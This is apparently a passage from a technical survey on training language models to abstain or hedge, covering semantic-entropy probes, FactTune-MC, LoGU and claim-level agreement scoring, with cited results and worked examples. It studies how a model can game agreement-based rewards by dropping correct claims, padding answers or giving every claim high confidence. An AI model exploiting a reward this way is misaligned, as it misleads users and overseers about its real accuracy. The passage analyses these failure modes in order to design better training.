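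Zhang and colleagues found that R-Tuning-U did better than sampling ten answers when the model is used and taking the share held by the most common answer as the confidence. They scored both methods by average precision, which is high when right answers rank above wrong ones. With LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, R-Tuning-U scored 94.4 out of 100 and sampling scored 87.9, although the sampled model had also been trained on the gold answers. The researchers suggest that learning to express uncertainty improves the answers themselves.

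Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate these effects. Let c be coverage, the fraction of questions answered, and r₀ the error rate of the original model when it answers everything. The risk, or error rate among the answers given, is then:

risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

A is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the fraction of declined questions that the original model got wrong. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. After training, it declines 300 questions, 240 of which it originally got wrong, and corrects a net 35 of its other answers. That leaves 125 errors among 700 answers, a risk of 17.9%. The formula gives the same result with A = 0.05 and D = 0.8.

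In a comparison at the same coverage, across three models and three datasets, TruthRL was no better than semantic entropy at choosing which questions to decline (D averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for semantic entropy). TruthRL's risk was lower because its answers were better (A averaged about 5 percentage points).

They therefore propose training a model only to answer correctly and deciding afterwards which answers to withhold. When a classifier on the model's hidden states made that decision, the average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL and 8.1 points lower than with R-Tuning. But both the accuracy training and the classifier use gold answers, so a developer who has only questions can't improve the model's answers this way. For that developer, the main benefit of training on agreement labels is that the trained model needs only one generation per user question,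 while sampling needs ten or eleven.

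## Reading semantic entropy from hidden states instead of sampling

A developer can avoid most of the sampling without fine-tuning the model. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's hidden states whether a question has high or low semantic entropy. The developer needs sampled answers to train the probe, but then only a single run of the model for each new question.

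### Building the probe

Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 questions when the answers were short and 1,000 when they were full sentences. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Generate a standard response to each question and save the hidden state at a chosen token and layer.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute their semantic entropy.
3. Choose a cut and mark each question "high" or "low".
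4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the mark from the hidden state.

None of these steps uses a gold answer. For the third, they choose the cut that makes each group as uniform as possible, by minimising this sum:

Σ (H − mean of low group)² + Σ (H − mean of high group)²

H is a question's entropy, and each sum covers one group. Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.61, 1.83 and 2.30. A cut between 0.33 and 1.61 gives a total of 0.32, while a cut between 1.61 and 1.83 gives 1.87, so the first cut is better.

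A cut chosen this way fits the data but may be too loose for abstention. In the example, a cut at 1 fits as well as one at 0.5 but is much less strict. A developer who wants the stricter rule can fit the probe to a cut at 0.5. Kossen and colleagues also tried splitting the questions into equal halves, and the probes did only slightly worse.

The logistic regression multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a probability:

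p(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

In Llama-2-7B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers per layer. In their main comparisons, Kossen and colleagues joined the hidden states from five neighbouring layers, so the probe had 20,480 weights but only 2,000 training questions. Because a probe with that many weights can memorise its training questions, the regression penalises large weights.

### Before or after the answer

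The probe can use the hidden state at the last token of the question, so a system can decline, search for documents or pass the question to a person without first generating an answer.

The other position is the second-last token, just before the marker that ends the answer. The model has to write its answer first, but the hidden state then also reflects what it wrote. Kossen and colleagues found that this position predicted entropy slightly better.

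Kossen and colleagues tested short answers from Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini on TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and Natural Questions. At the second-last token, the AUROC for separating high from low semantic entropy was between 0.7 and 0.95, and it generally rose towards the later layers. With sentence-length answers from Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, the AUROC more often peaked in the middle layers. They suggest that the last layers mostly prepare the next token, which in a full sentence often has little to do with the uncertain fact.

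Some of the highest values come from probes recognising the form of the question. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, whose entropy is low even when the model is guessing, so a probe can score well there just by identifying them. Llama-2-7B's values on BioASQ were very high even in early layers.

Another experiment suggests that the probe doesn't depend only on such shortcuts. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, Llama-2-7B's average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted chance of high entropy had been concentrated around 0.9, and it also fell, even though the probe was trained on questions without passages.

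### Compared with probes trained on correctness

A correctness probe has the same design but learns from gold labels instead of entropy. Kossen and colleagues compared how well the two kinds of probe detected wrong answers.

When trained and tested on the same dataset, correctness probes did better than semantic-entropy probes for Llama-2-7B on every dataset except Natural Questions. Across all models, the two kinds performed about equally, with average differences ranging from 2.8 AUROC points (hundredths) in favour of semantic-entropy probes to 2.0 points in favour of correctness probes.

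On datasets that neither probe had trained on, semantic-entropy probes did better for every model. With short answers, they led by 10.5 points for Mistral-7B, 9.9 for Phi-3 Mini and 7.7 for Llama-2-7B, and with sentence-length answers they led by 6.2 points for Llama-3-70B. Sampling ten answers and computing the entropy directly still worked better than either probe.

Later tests tend to favour correctness probes when the probes are trained and tested on the same dataset. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, and *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven. In both papers, the probes run before the model answers. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

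| Study and dataset | Sampled entropy | Semantic-entropy probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| Four models, BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| Four models, MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |
| Seven models, TriviaQA | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| Seven models, MMLU | 0.663 | 0.628 | 0.679 |

The four-model study had only 150 test questions per dataset, so its smaller differences could be due to chance. It trained its probes on 700 questions, while the seven-model study used 4,000 and found a much smaller gap on TriviaQA. More training data may therefore help the semantic-entropy probe catch up, as Kossen and colleagues expected, although the two studies also used different models and numbers of samples.

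The two probes make partly different mistakes. When Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues combined the probes' outputs, the average AUROC on TriviaQA rose to 0.824, almost matching sampled entropy. The combination added little on the other two datasets, and training it requires gold answers.

### Why entropy might transfer better

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for their result on new datasets. Entropy is a property of the model, so the model's hidden states should represent it more directly than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model and on noisy grading. A correctness probe may also learn features that help only on its training dataset, such as which topics the model usually gets wrong there.

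To support the first explanation, they point out that their probes predicted entropy more accurately than correctness probes predicted correctness. But predicting entropy well helps detect errors only to the extent that entropy indicates errors. On MMLU, sampled entropy had an AUROC of only 0.663, and the correctness probe scored higher using only the question. So correctness isn't too noisy for a probe to learn, at least on familiar data.

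More evidence supports the second explanation, at least for why correctness probes fail. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they did worse than chance, but a new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The hidden states still separated right answers from wrong ones, but along a direction almost unrelated to the one for TruthfulQA. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports that hidden-state probes lost 0.299 AUROC on average outside their training domain.

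Other correctness probes transferred well, especially between similar tasks. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), probes trained on GSM8K worked on OlympiadBench, a set of much harder problems, and vice versa. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) also found good transfer between maths datasets, but results were unstable when probes trained on logic puzzles were tested on maths.

How well a probe works on new datasets also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared correctness probes with a rule that always predicts the more common outcome. On new datasets, the probe for a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over the rule, while the probes for Gemma and Qwen models did worse than the rule on average.

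Training on several datasets at once can greatly improve performance on unfamiliar data. In *The Confidence Manifold*, it raised the AUROC on such data from 0.532 to 0.848 for Qwen2-1.5B, though it barely helped the smallest GPT-2 model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of true and false statement transferred to some other kinds but not all, while a probe trained on all the kinds worked on each. This second result shows that a direction common to all the kinds exists, but it doesn't test unfamiliar data.

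This matters for the original comparison because Kossen and colleagues computed their average leads with probes trained on one dataset at a time. A correctness probe trained on several datasets might have narrowed the gap. The later results don't show whether it would, since they either compare the two kinds of probe on familiar data or test only correctness probes on new data. The evidence that semantic entropy probes do better on unseen tasks therefore still comes mainly from the 2024 experiments, which used question-answering datasets and models that are now old.

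### Labelling 100,000 questions from 5,000

A developer can use a probe to make training labels for a large set of questions. With 100,000 questions, for example, the developer could sample ten answers to each of 5,000, fit the probe, and use it to label the other 95,000. The costs below use the same assumed prices as the hospital example.

| Item | Sample all 100,000 | Sample 5,000, then use a probe |
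|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Standard responses | 100,000 | up to 100,000 |
| Cost of generation | $330 | up to $45 |
| Entailment checks | 1.8 to 9 million | 90,000 to 450,000 |
| Cost of checks by a 70-billion-parameter model | $12,000 to $62,000 | $600 to $3,100 |

The number of generations falls by at least 86%, from 1.1 million to at most 150,000. Most of the money saved comes from the checks. The standard responses are still needed as training targets for questions labelled "answer", but a probe at the last question token makes them unnecessary for questions labelled "abstain". If 40% of the 95,000 questions get that label, the total falls to 112,000 generations, 90% fewer than the original 1.1 million.

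The developer should draw the 5,000 questions at random from the whole set, so that the probe doesn't have to work on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The developer could also fit the probe on 4,000 and keep 1,000 to check how often its labels match those from sampling. If the labels differ on 15% of the 1,000, the standard error of that figure is about one percentage point. This check doesn't require gold answers.

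Those differences usually add label noise. In the earlier example, agreement labels were wrong on 20% of questions. If a probe flips 15% of the labels, whether or not they were right, the share of wrong labels rises to 29%. The probe will probably err most often on borderline questions, so the developer could sample those as well. Suppose the probe gives a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 for 30% of the 95,000 questions. Drawing ten samples for each of these brings the total to 435,000 generations, 60% fewer than sampling everything.

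None of the studies discussed so far fine-tuned a model on abstention labels from a semantic-entropy probe. Kossen and colleagues suggest training probes on more unlabelled questions, but use the probes only to detect errors. Ni and colleagues found that two samples per question trained a model as well as twenty, which is some reason to think that imperfect labels from a probe could work too. However, the errors in their labels were random, and random errors tend to cancel out. A probe that labels every yes-or-no question "answer" makes the same error each time, and the fine-tuned model could learn it.

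Fine-tuning on these labels may also add little, because the probe can already make the decision from the question. The main benefit of fine-tuning would be a model that declines in any software without an extra component.

### Deciding when the user asks

The developer can instead use the probe to decide whether the model should answer each user's question. The model has to process the question anyway, so applying the probe adds almost no computation. As with sampling at answer time, the developer can adjust the answer rate without retraining. Using the probe requires access to the hidden states, which companies that sell models through an online interface usually don't provide. Later fine-tuning can change the hidden states, so the developer would need to test the probe again and perhaps refit it.

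Leaving the model unchanged protects its other abilities. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) trained models to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. Fine-tuning on the decision alone reduced maths performance to 34% of its original level on average. Using a separate probe on the question preserved maths performance because the probe does not change the model.

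But the probe was less accurate than the best training method. On maths problems, it scored about 0.70 out of 1 for the two decisions, while reinforcement learning scored about 0.84 and also preserved the models' maths performance. Yang and colleagues made their labels by checking five attempts against gold answers, so these results compare ways of making the decision and provide little evidence about agreement as a source of labels.

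A weak probe can do harm if a system acts on it too readily. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) fitted semantic-entropy probes to three small models that write code, grouping programs by what they do. Predicted uncertainty correlated with passing the tests at −0.196 to −0.475, where −1 would be perfect. The system wrote a new program whenever the probe indicated high uncertainty. This lowered the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, by 3 to 10 percentage points in every set-up. The new attempts often replaced correct programs with wrong ones. A system that abstained instead wouldn't introduce new errors this way, but it would withhold those correct programs.

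*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) uses the probes to detect false statements by models that answer from retrieved documents. It reports accuracy 3% to 10% higher than an earlier detector's, but it replaced both of that detector's scores at once, so we can't tell from the gain whether a correctness probe would have done as well.

### What a perfect probe would still miss

A semantic-entropy probe learns to predict agreement, so even a perfect probe reproduces the errors in agreement labels. In the earlier set of 1,000 questions, it would label the 80 consistent wrong answers "answer" and the 120 inconsistent right answers "abstain".

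More training data can bring the probe closer to sampled entropy, but it can't correct the mistakes that sampled entropy makes itself.

The hidden states may contain signs of these errors even when the answers don't. In an illustrative maths case from Liang and colleagues, a model with half a billion parameters repeated a wrong answer, but its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. A semantic-entropy probe is not trained to detect such a sign, because its training data mark the question as low entropy. Training a probe to recognise it requires examples of confident answers marked right or wrong.

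## Long answers: hedging or dropping single claims

Labeling each question "answer" or "abstain" works when the answer is a single fact. But if a user asks for a biography, the model might write 18 sound claims and four guesses. The label "answer" would then train the model to repeat the guesses, and "abstain" would train it to withhold the sound claims, so no agreement threshold avoids both mistakes.

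Comparing whole texts doesn't help either. Even if each of the 22 claims had a 95% chance of appearing in another sample, only 32% of samples would contain all of them. Real biographies vary far more, because each one mentions different facts. Two-way entailment would put almost every sample in its own cluster, so the entropy would be near its maximum for famous and obscure people alike. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) also rejects using a single score for a long response, because it can't reflect which claims are correct.

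### Scoring one claim at a time

A developer can apply the agreement test to each claim instead:

1. Split the text into claims that each contain one piece of information and make sense alone. "He was born there in 1805" becomes one claim about the place and one about the year, both with the person's name.
2. Turn each claim into a question and sample short answers. Alternatively, sample more full-length texts and check whether each one supports the claim.
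3. Compute the share of answers or texts that support the claim.
4. Keep the claim if the share is above a threshold. Otherwise hedge it or drop it.
5. Have a language model join the results into a readable text, which becomes the training target.

SelfCheckGPT compares full-length samples and scores each sentence separately. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways to score a sentence: measuring its similarity in meaning to the samples, asking multiple-choice questions about it, counting how often its words occur in the samples, using an entailment model, and asking a language model whether a sample supports it. The entailment version ignores "neutral" and uses only the scores for "entailment" and "contradiction".

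A sentence can contain a right place and a wrong year, so one score per sentence has the same problem as one score per biography, on a smaller scale. *IUQ* (2026) starts from a simple score for single claims:

agreement = samples that entail the claim / all samples

This simple check seems hard to beat. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), comparing claims with whole samples had the best precision-recall score in every scenario. It did at least as well as asking questions about each claim or building a graph of all the claims in all the samples. With 22 claims and ten samples, the check takes 220 comparisons, while the graph would take around 660.

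### One paragraph, revised two ways

Suppose a model writes: "Ferdinand de Lesseps was a French diplomat. He organised the building of the Suez Canal. He was born in 1803 and joined the Académie française in 1884." The developer turns the four claims into questions and samples ten answers to each. The answers here are invented.

| Claim | Question | Ten answers | Share matching the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
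| French diplomat | What was his profession? | diplomat 9, engineer 1 | 0.9 |
| organised the Suez Canal | Which canal did he succeed in building? | Suez 10 | 1.0 |
| born in 1803 | In what year was he born? | 1805 seven times, 1803 twice, 1807 once | 0.2 |
| joined the Académie in 1884 | In what year did he join the Académie française? | 1884 five times, 1885 three times, 1880 twice | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the first two claims stay. The hedged version could read: "Ferdinand de Lesseps was a French diplomat who organised the building of the Suez Canal. I'm not sure when he was born. He joined the Académie française, possibly in 1884." The shortened version keeps only the first sentence.

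The original gave the wrong birth year, 1803 (de Lesseps was born in 1805), but 1884 was right. The shortened version omits both years. The hedged version keeps 1884, which the reader can check, but omits 1803 because eight of the ten answers disagreed with it, and even "possibly in 1803" would have given the reader a false date.

The developer could also replace 1803 with 1805, the most common answer, but its share of 0.7 is below the threshold.

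### FactTune-MC: using claim agreement to choose between whole texts

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, trained models on claim agreement without hedging or editing any claim. Their method, FactTune-MC (for "model confidence"), scores whole responses and trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt at temperature 1. They used ten biographies for each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions.
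2. Have GPT-3.5 split each response into claims and turn each claim into a question.
3. Sample 20 answers to each question from a base model, which may also guard against the overconfidence that chat training can cause.
4. Group the answers by meaning and use the majority share as the claim's score.
5. Average the claim scores to get a score for the response.
6. Pair up the responses to each prompt and mark the one with the higher score as preferred. Discard ties.
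7. Fine-tune the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The questions have to be specific. Tian and colleagues give the example of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. If the question is "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", a model's answers might be split between "cello" and "basketball" even though the model can correctly name his instrument. Asking "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" avoids this.

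Each set of ten responses forms 45 pairs, so the biographies provide up to 13,320 pairs and the medical answers up to 13,500. At about 26 claims per biography, scoring all 2,960 biographies takes about 1.5 million short answers. Tian and colleagues cite a cost of about $2,000 for people to check 505 biographies. At that rate, checking all 2,960 would cost roughly $12,000.

DPO raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. Let a be the change in the log-probability of the preferred text since the start of training, and b the change for the rejected text. The loss for one pair is:

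loss = −ln σ(β(a − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The constant β controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. At first a and b are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, if a rises to 10 and b falls to −10, the loss drops to 0.13. The loss treats each text as a whole, so if the preferred biography contains a false date, training makes that date more probable too.

Another weakness of the claim score is that it measures the size of the largest group of answers, regardless of whether that group agrees with the claim. In the example above, "born in 1803" would score 0.7 because seven answers are 1805. FactTune-MC therefore rewards a model for writing about subjects on which its answers agree, even when the text contradicts those answers. Comparing the answers with the claim, as in the table, would fix this with almost no extra computation.

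Tian and colleagues also took all their confidence samples from Llama-1-7B, even when they trained Llama-2-7B. Their Llama-2 results therefore show that agreement among one model's samples can help train a related model, but not whether agreement among Llama-2's own samples would have worked better.

Grouping answers by simple word matching worked better than having GPT-3.5 judge whether they were equivalent. With majority share as the score, 84.0% of biography claims were correct with word matching and 79.4% with GPT-3.5. Tian and colleagues suspect that word matching distorts all the scores in the same direction, while GPT-3.5 errs in both directions. DPO uses only which of two responses scores higher, so a shared distortion does less harm. With word matching, majority share did better than entropy on biographies (84.0% against 81.0%) but worse on medical questions (67.3% against 71.1%).

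### Counting right and wrong claims separately

Tian and colleagues compared FactTune-MC with FactTune-FS, which ranks responses by FActScore instead. FActScore splits a text into claims and uses a language model to check each one against Wikipedia. The table shows the average number of right and wrong claims per response. "Before" refers to the model with only ordinary supervised fine-tuning on sampled responses.

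| Model and task | Right: before | Right: FS | Right: MC | Wrong: before | Wrong: FS | Wrong: MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 | 14.8 | 10.6 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 | 17.1 | 11.3 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.8 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2, medical | 11.8 | 12.5 | 11.4 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

FactTune-FS increased right claims and reduced wrong ones in all four cases. FactTune-MC reduced wrong claims in three cases, but it also reduced right claims in each of them. Llama-1's biographies had 76% fewer wrong claims after FactTune-MC but also 23% fewer right ones, and the total fell from 26 claims to 13.5. In the fourth case, Llama-1 on medical questions, FactTune-MC increased both right and wrong claims.

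The comparison favours FactTune-FS somewhat, because FActScore supplied both its training signal and the test. But human raters using Wikipedia confirmed its improvement, finding that the share of correct claims in Llama-1's biographies rose from 58% to 85%. Tian and colleagues didn't report a similar human check for FactTune-MC.

FactTune-MC doesn't always shorten the text. On Llama-2-Chat, which already had chat training, it raised the number of correct claims per biography from 19.0 to 20.9 and lowered the number of wrong ones from 6.4 to 4.8.

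### Scoring better by saying less

If an answer's score is the average agreement of its claims, a model can raise the score by leaving claims out. In the earlier biography with 22 claims, if the 18 sound claims average 0.9 and the four guesses average 0.3, the whole answer scores about 0.79. Dropping the guesses raises the score to 0.9. Keeping only the three sound claims with perfect agreement raises it to 1.0, although this also removes 15 sound claims.

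| Version | Claims | Average agreement | Sum of (agreement − 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 22 | 0.79 | 4.2 |
| the sound claims | 18 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
| the three best-known facts | 3 | 1.00 | 1.2 |

Average agreement ranks a three-fact biography above a full one with no errors. The sum in the last column ranks the 18 sound claims first, because each claim with agreement above 0.6 adds to the total. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a similar reward based on correctness instead of agreement. A correct claim adds 0.4 to the reward and a wrong one subtracts 0.6, so a claim is worth including only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. A developer could use agreement scores in the same formula, though Liu and Wang didn't test that.

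Other experiments also show this shortcut in real models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on whichever of ten responses had the highest share of correct claims according to a web-based checker. The average share across six datasets rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of correct claims per response fell from 23.5 to 17.5. For DPO, they used only pairs of responses whose lengths differed by at most 10%. A developer could apply the same filter to pairs ranked by agreement.

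Rewarding detail can encourage padding. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Reinforcement learning that rewarded both accuracy and the number of correct claims produced 38.3 correct claims per response, and 74.5% of claims were correct. But a GPT-4o judge preferred these responses to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. Replacing the reward for detail with one for relevance and quality raised the preference rate to 54.4% but lowered the share of correct claims to 68.1%.

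A model could pad its answers in the same way under claim agreement, since its samples will agree on general facts about immigration law. Someone also has to check whether the text answers the question, because counting right and wrong claims isn't enough to detect the padding.

Training on whole biographies may also fail to improve other kinds of answers. In *Beyond Under-Alignment* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), DPO on biographies ranked by FActScore raised the share of correct claims in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's biographies from 86.4% to 91.9%, but accuracy on questions with false premises fell from 82.9% to 56.0%. Yuan and colleagues think that preferences between whole texts don't identify which fact was wrong. They asked the model repeatedly whether single claims were true and, where its verdicts varied, added training pairs with the right verdict marked as better than the wrong one.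 Accuracy on false-premise questions recovered to 67.3%. The average over four tests rose from 72.6 to 76.2, still below the original model's 78.2.

### Asking the model whether its claim is true

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) keep most of the FactTune-MC procedure but replace the repeated answers with a true-or-false question. They show the model each question with the claim as a proposed answer, ask whether the claim is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as the score. This takes one run per claim instead of 20 sampled answers. They argue that a model can sometimes recognise a false statement even when it can't reliably produce the true one.

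The basic version was overconfident, so they also trained the model to judge answers. They sampled answers to about 50,000 prompts based on Wikipedia and 32,500 from multiple-choice tasks, compared them with the gold answers, and trained the model to label the right ones true and the wrong ones false. This improved version still doesn't need gold answers for the biographies, but it needs many for other questions.

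The table gives right and wrong claims per biography and the average FActScore.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | none | 7.7 | 16.9 | 30.7% |
| | FactTune-MC | 11.0 | 21.3 | 30.9% |
| | basic self-evaluation | 6.2 | 13.2 | 31.3% |
| | self-evaluation trained on gold answers | 8.5 | 13.5 | 38.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | none | 8.8 | 12.7 | 40.5% |
| | FactTune-MC | 12.6 | 16.2 | 42.7% |
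| | basic self-evaluation | 8.5 | 11.2 | 42.7% |
| | self-evaluation trained on gold answers | 12.1 | 14.4 | 46.5% |

Without gold answers, self-evaluation and agreement among samples gave almost the same accuracy. FactTune-MC, which uses agreement among samples, made both models write more claims, right and wrong alike, while basic self-evaluation made them write fewer of each. The clear gain in accuracy came from training the evaluator on gold answers.

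FactTune-MC did much worse here than in the original experiments. Zhang, Peng and colleagues say this may be because they used few training prompts, so the table is weak evidence against the method. Basic self-evaluation also does poorly where the model knows little. On a set of medical exam questions, its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.528, close to guessing, and training on gold answers raised it only to 0.604.

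### Training a model to hedge

In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train models to admit uncertainty about particular details. They split each response into claims and check them against Wikipedia or search results. They rewrite refuted claims as admissions of uncertainty, such as "I am not sure when she was born", and GPT-4o joins the claims into a new response. They first train the model on these responses with supervised fine-tuning, then use DPO to teach it which claims to hedge. The preferred text hedges false claims, and the least preferred text hedges true claims and states the false ones.

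To keep the text readable, the recipe limits hedges to a chosen fraction of the claims and drops the remaining false ones. At a limit of 20%, a biography gets one hedge for every four correct claims. Mistral-7B's original biographies averaged 17.7 correct and 27.9 false claims, so the training text would contain about four hedges and omit more than 20 false claims.

The trained Mistral model behaved similarly:

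| Test set | Right claims | Wrong claims | Hedges after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 |
| WildHallu | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 |

On biographies, the model lost 5.4 correct claims and 21.4 wrong ones, which looks like a good trade. On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, the model was already mostly right, and it lost 6.6 correct claims and only 2.5 wrong ones.

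Some hedges are also unnecessary. Yang, Zhang and colleagues count a hedge as accurate if it concerns a specific detail that the model gets wrong when asked directly. For Mistral, 81% of hedges on biographies met this standard, but only 55% of those on LongFact did.

Instead of using a fact-checker, a developer could decide which claims to hedge by how much sampled answers agree on them. The labels should then come from the model being trained. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on Mistral's responses instead of its own, the share of stated biography claims that were correct fell from 71.4% to 69.2%.

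Their hedges remove the doubtful detail. In contrast, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) adds hedges to one-sentence answers without changing what the answers assert. A hedge of this kind, such as "possibly in 1884", suits a claim with moderate agreement among the samples, while "I'm not sure when" is safer if most samples contradict the claim.

Hedges can also express degrees of confidence. According to Yang, Zhang and colleagues, linguistic calibration, which Band and colleagues introduced in 2024, aims to give each statement a verbal confidence that matches its chance of being right. Liu and Wang have the model list its claims, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1. A program drops claims that score below a threshold, and the final text shows the scores for the rest.

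Liu and Wang first train the model to give accurate confidence numbers, again using a fact-checker, and then train it to make more accurate claims. Rewarding both together failed because the model learned to give every claim high confidence. Even with separate stages, the confidence numbers were only moderately informative. The AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667 on FactBench, a set of difficult user prompts, but fell from 0.691 to 0.676 on biographies. A strict threshold would therefore also remove many correct claims.

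### When to hedge and when to drop

When a model drops an uncertain claim instead of hedging it, the reader can't tell that anything is missing. This matters most when the missing fact could affect a decision. If a model is unsure whether two drugs interact, hedging is better, because dropping the claim could make the combination seem safe. Dropping a minor detail from a biography, such as the name of a primary school, is usually fine.

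Too many hedges make a text less useful. In a human evaluation by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, responses from a model trained with a 20% limit were the most helpful, ahead of the original model's. At 60%, both helpfulness and fluency fell. Specific hedges are also more useful than general ones. Their models that were only prompted to express uncertainty often wrote that they had no detailed information about someone's early life, which doesn't tell the reader that a particular date may be wrong.

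Accuracy scores usually count only firm claims, so they don't distinguish hedging a claim from dropping it. Both revisions of the de Lesseps paragraph score 100%, even though the hedged one gives the reader more information.

### Errors peculiar to long text

Vague claims can get high agreement scores while telling the reader almost nothing. For example, nearly every biography of an engineer supports "He made important contributions to his field". The ten answers about de Lesseps's birth disagree on the year, but all support "He was born in the early nineteenth century". Less specific wording can honestly express what the model knows, but training that rewards agreement also rewards empty statements. Yuan and colleagues give "his insights are unparalleled" as an example of the vague praise that factuality training might encourage, although they found that their models' main problem was learning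 too little from the training. A developer can find such claims by replacing the person's name with that of someone else in the same profession. If the claim is just as plausible, it probably adds little.

True claims can also be missing from the other samples. Suppose three of ten biographies say that de Lesseps joined the Académie française, and the other seven don't mention the Académie. The share of samples that entail the claim is 0.3, the same as if those seven had denied it. The score partly measures how often the model mentions a fact, so filtering by it drops obscure but correct details.

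The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT avoids counting a sample's silence about a claim as disagreement, but a silent sample still affects the score. If the entailment model gives such a sample 95% "neutral", 3% "contradiction" and 2% "entailment", removing "neutral" and rescaling the rest produces a 60% chance of contradiction. It would be better to leave silent samples out and compute support / (support + contradiction), then ask the model a direct question whenever only a few samples mention the subject.

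Direct questions can reveal the answer, and some of the prompts that Tian and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 do this. One turns a claim about breast cancer into a question asking whether its symptoms include a lump in or near the breast, so a model can just say yes. If the claim names a false symptom and the model says no 20 times, FactTune-MC still gives the claim a perfect score, because it measures only the size of the largest group of matching answers. With just two possible answers, the score can't fall below 0.5. Such questions may be one reason the method did less well on medical answers, but Tian and colleagues didn't test this.

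Leaks can be harder to notice when a question assumes part of the claim. "In what year did he join the Académie française?" assumes that de Lesseps was a member, so the answers test only the year. A model could give the same year ten times for someone who never joined. The developer can make membership a separate claim and check it against full-length samples. Averaging scores over several questions per claim, as *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* does with five, reduces the effect of one badly worded question but doesn't help if all the questions contain the same assumption.

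Claims in a long text also depend on one another. If a model first confuses two people called John Smith, it may then describe the wrong man's career, and each later claim will fit the first mistake. *IUQ* therefore raises the uncertainty of claims that follow unreliable ones. When a developer drops an early claim, the later claims that rely on it need checking again, because they may still describe the wrong man.

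## Reasoning models: agreement among sampled chains

A reasoning model writes a chain of intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. Two chains almost never match word for word, so a developer who wants agreement labels has to choose which part of the output to compare.

### What to compare

Take a short problem: "A shirt costs $40. A shop takes 20% off, then a further 10% off the reduced price. What does the customer pay?" A model might write any of these chains:

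| Chain | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% of 40 is 8, which leaves 32; 10% of 32 is 3.20 | $28.80 |
| B | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72; 0.72 × 40 | $28.80 |
| C | 20% + 10% = 30%; 30% of 40 is 12 | $28 |
| D | 100% − 30% = 70%; 0.7 × 40 | $28 |

Chains A and B share no intermediate results, yet both are correct. C and D also use different steps, but both wrongly apply the second discount to the original price. A model that usually interprets the question this way could answer $28 in all ten samples, with correct arithmetic each time.

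Most methods compare only final answers. *PaceReasoner* (2026), for example, trains a model without gold answers by putting the final answers in a standard form and counting votes. Numbers and option letters are easy to match, so comparing them usually requires no entailment model.

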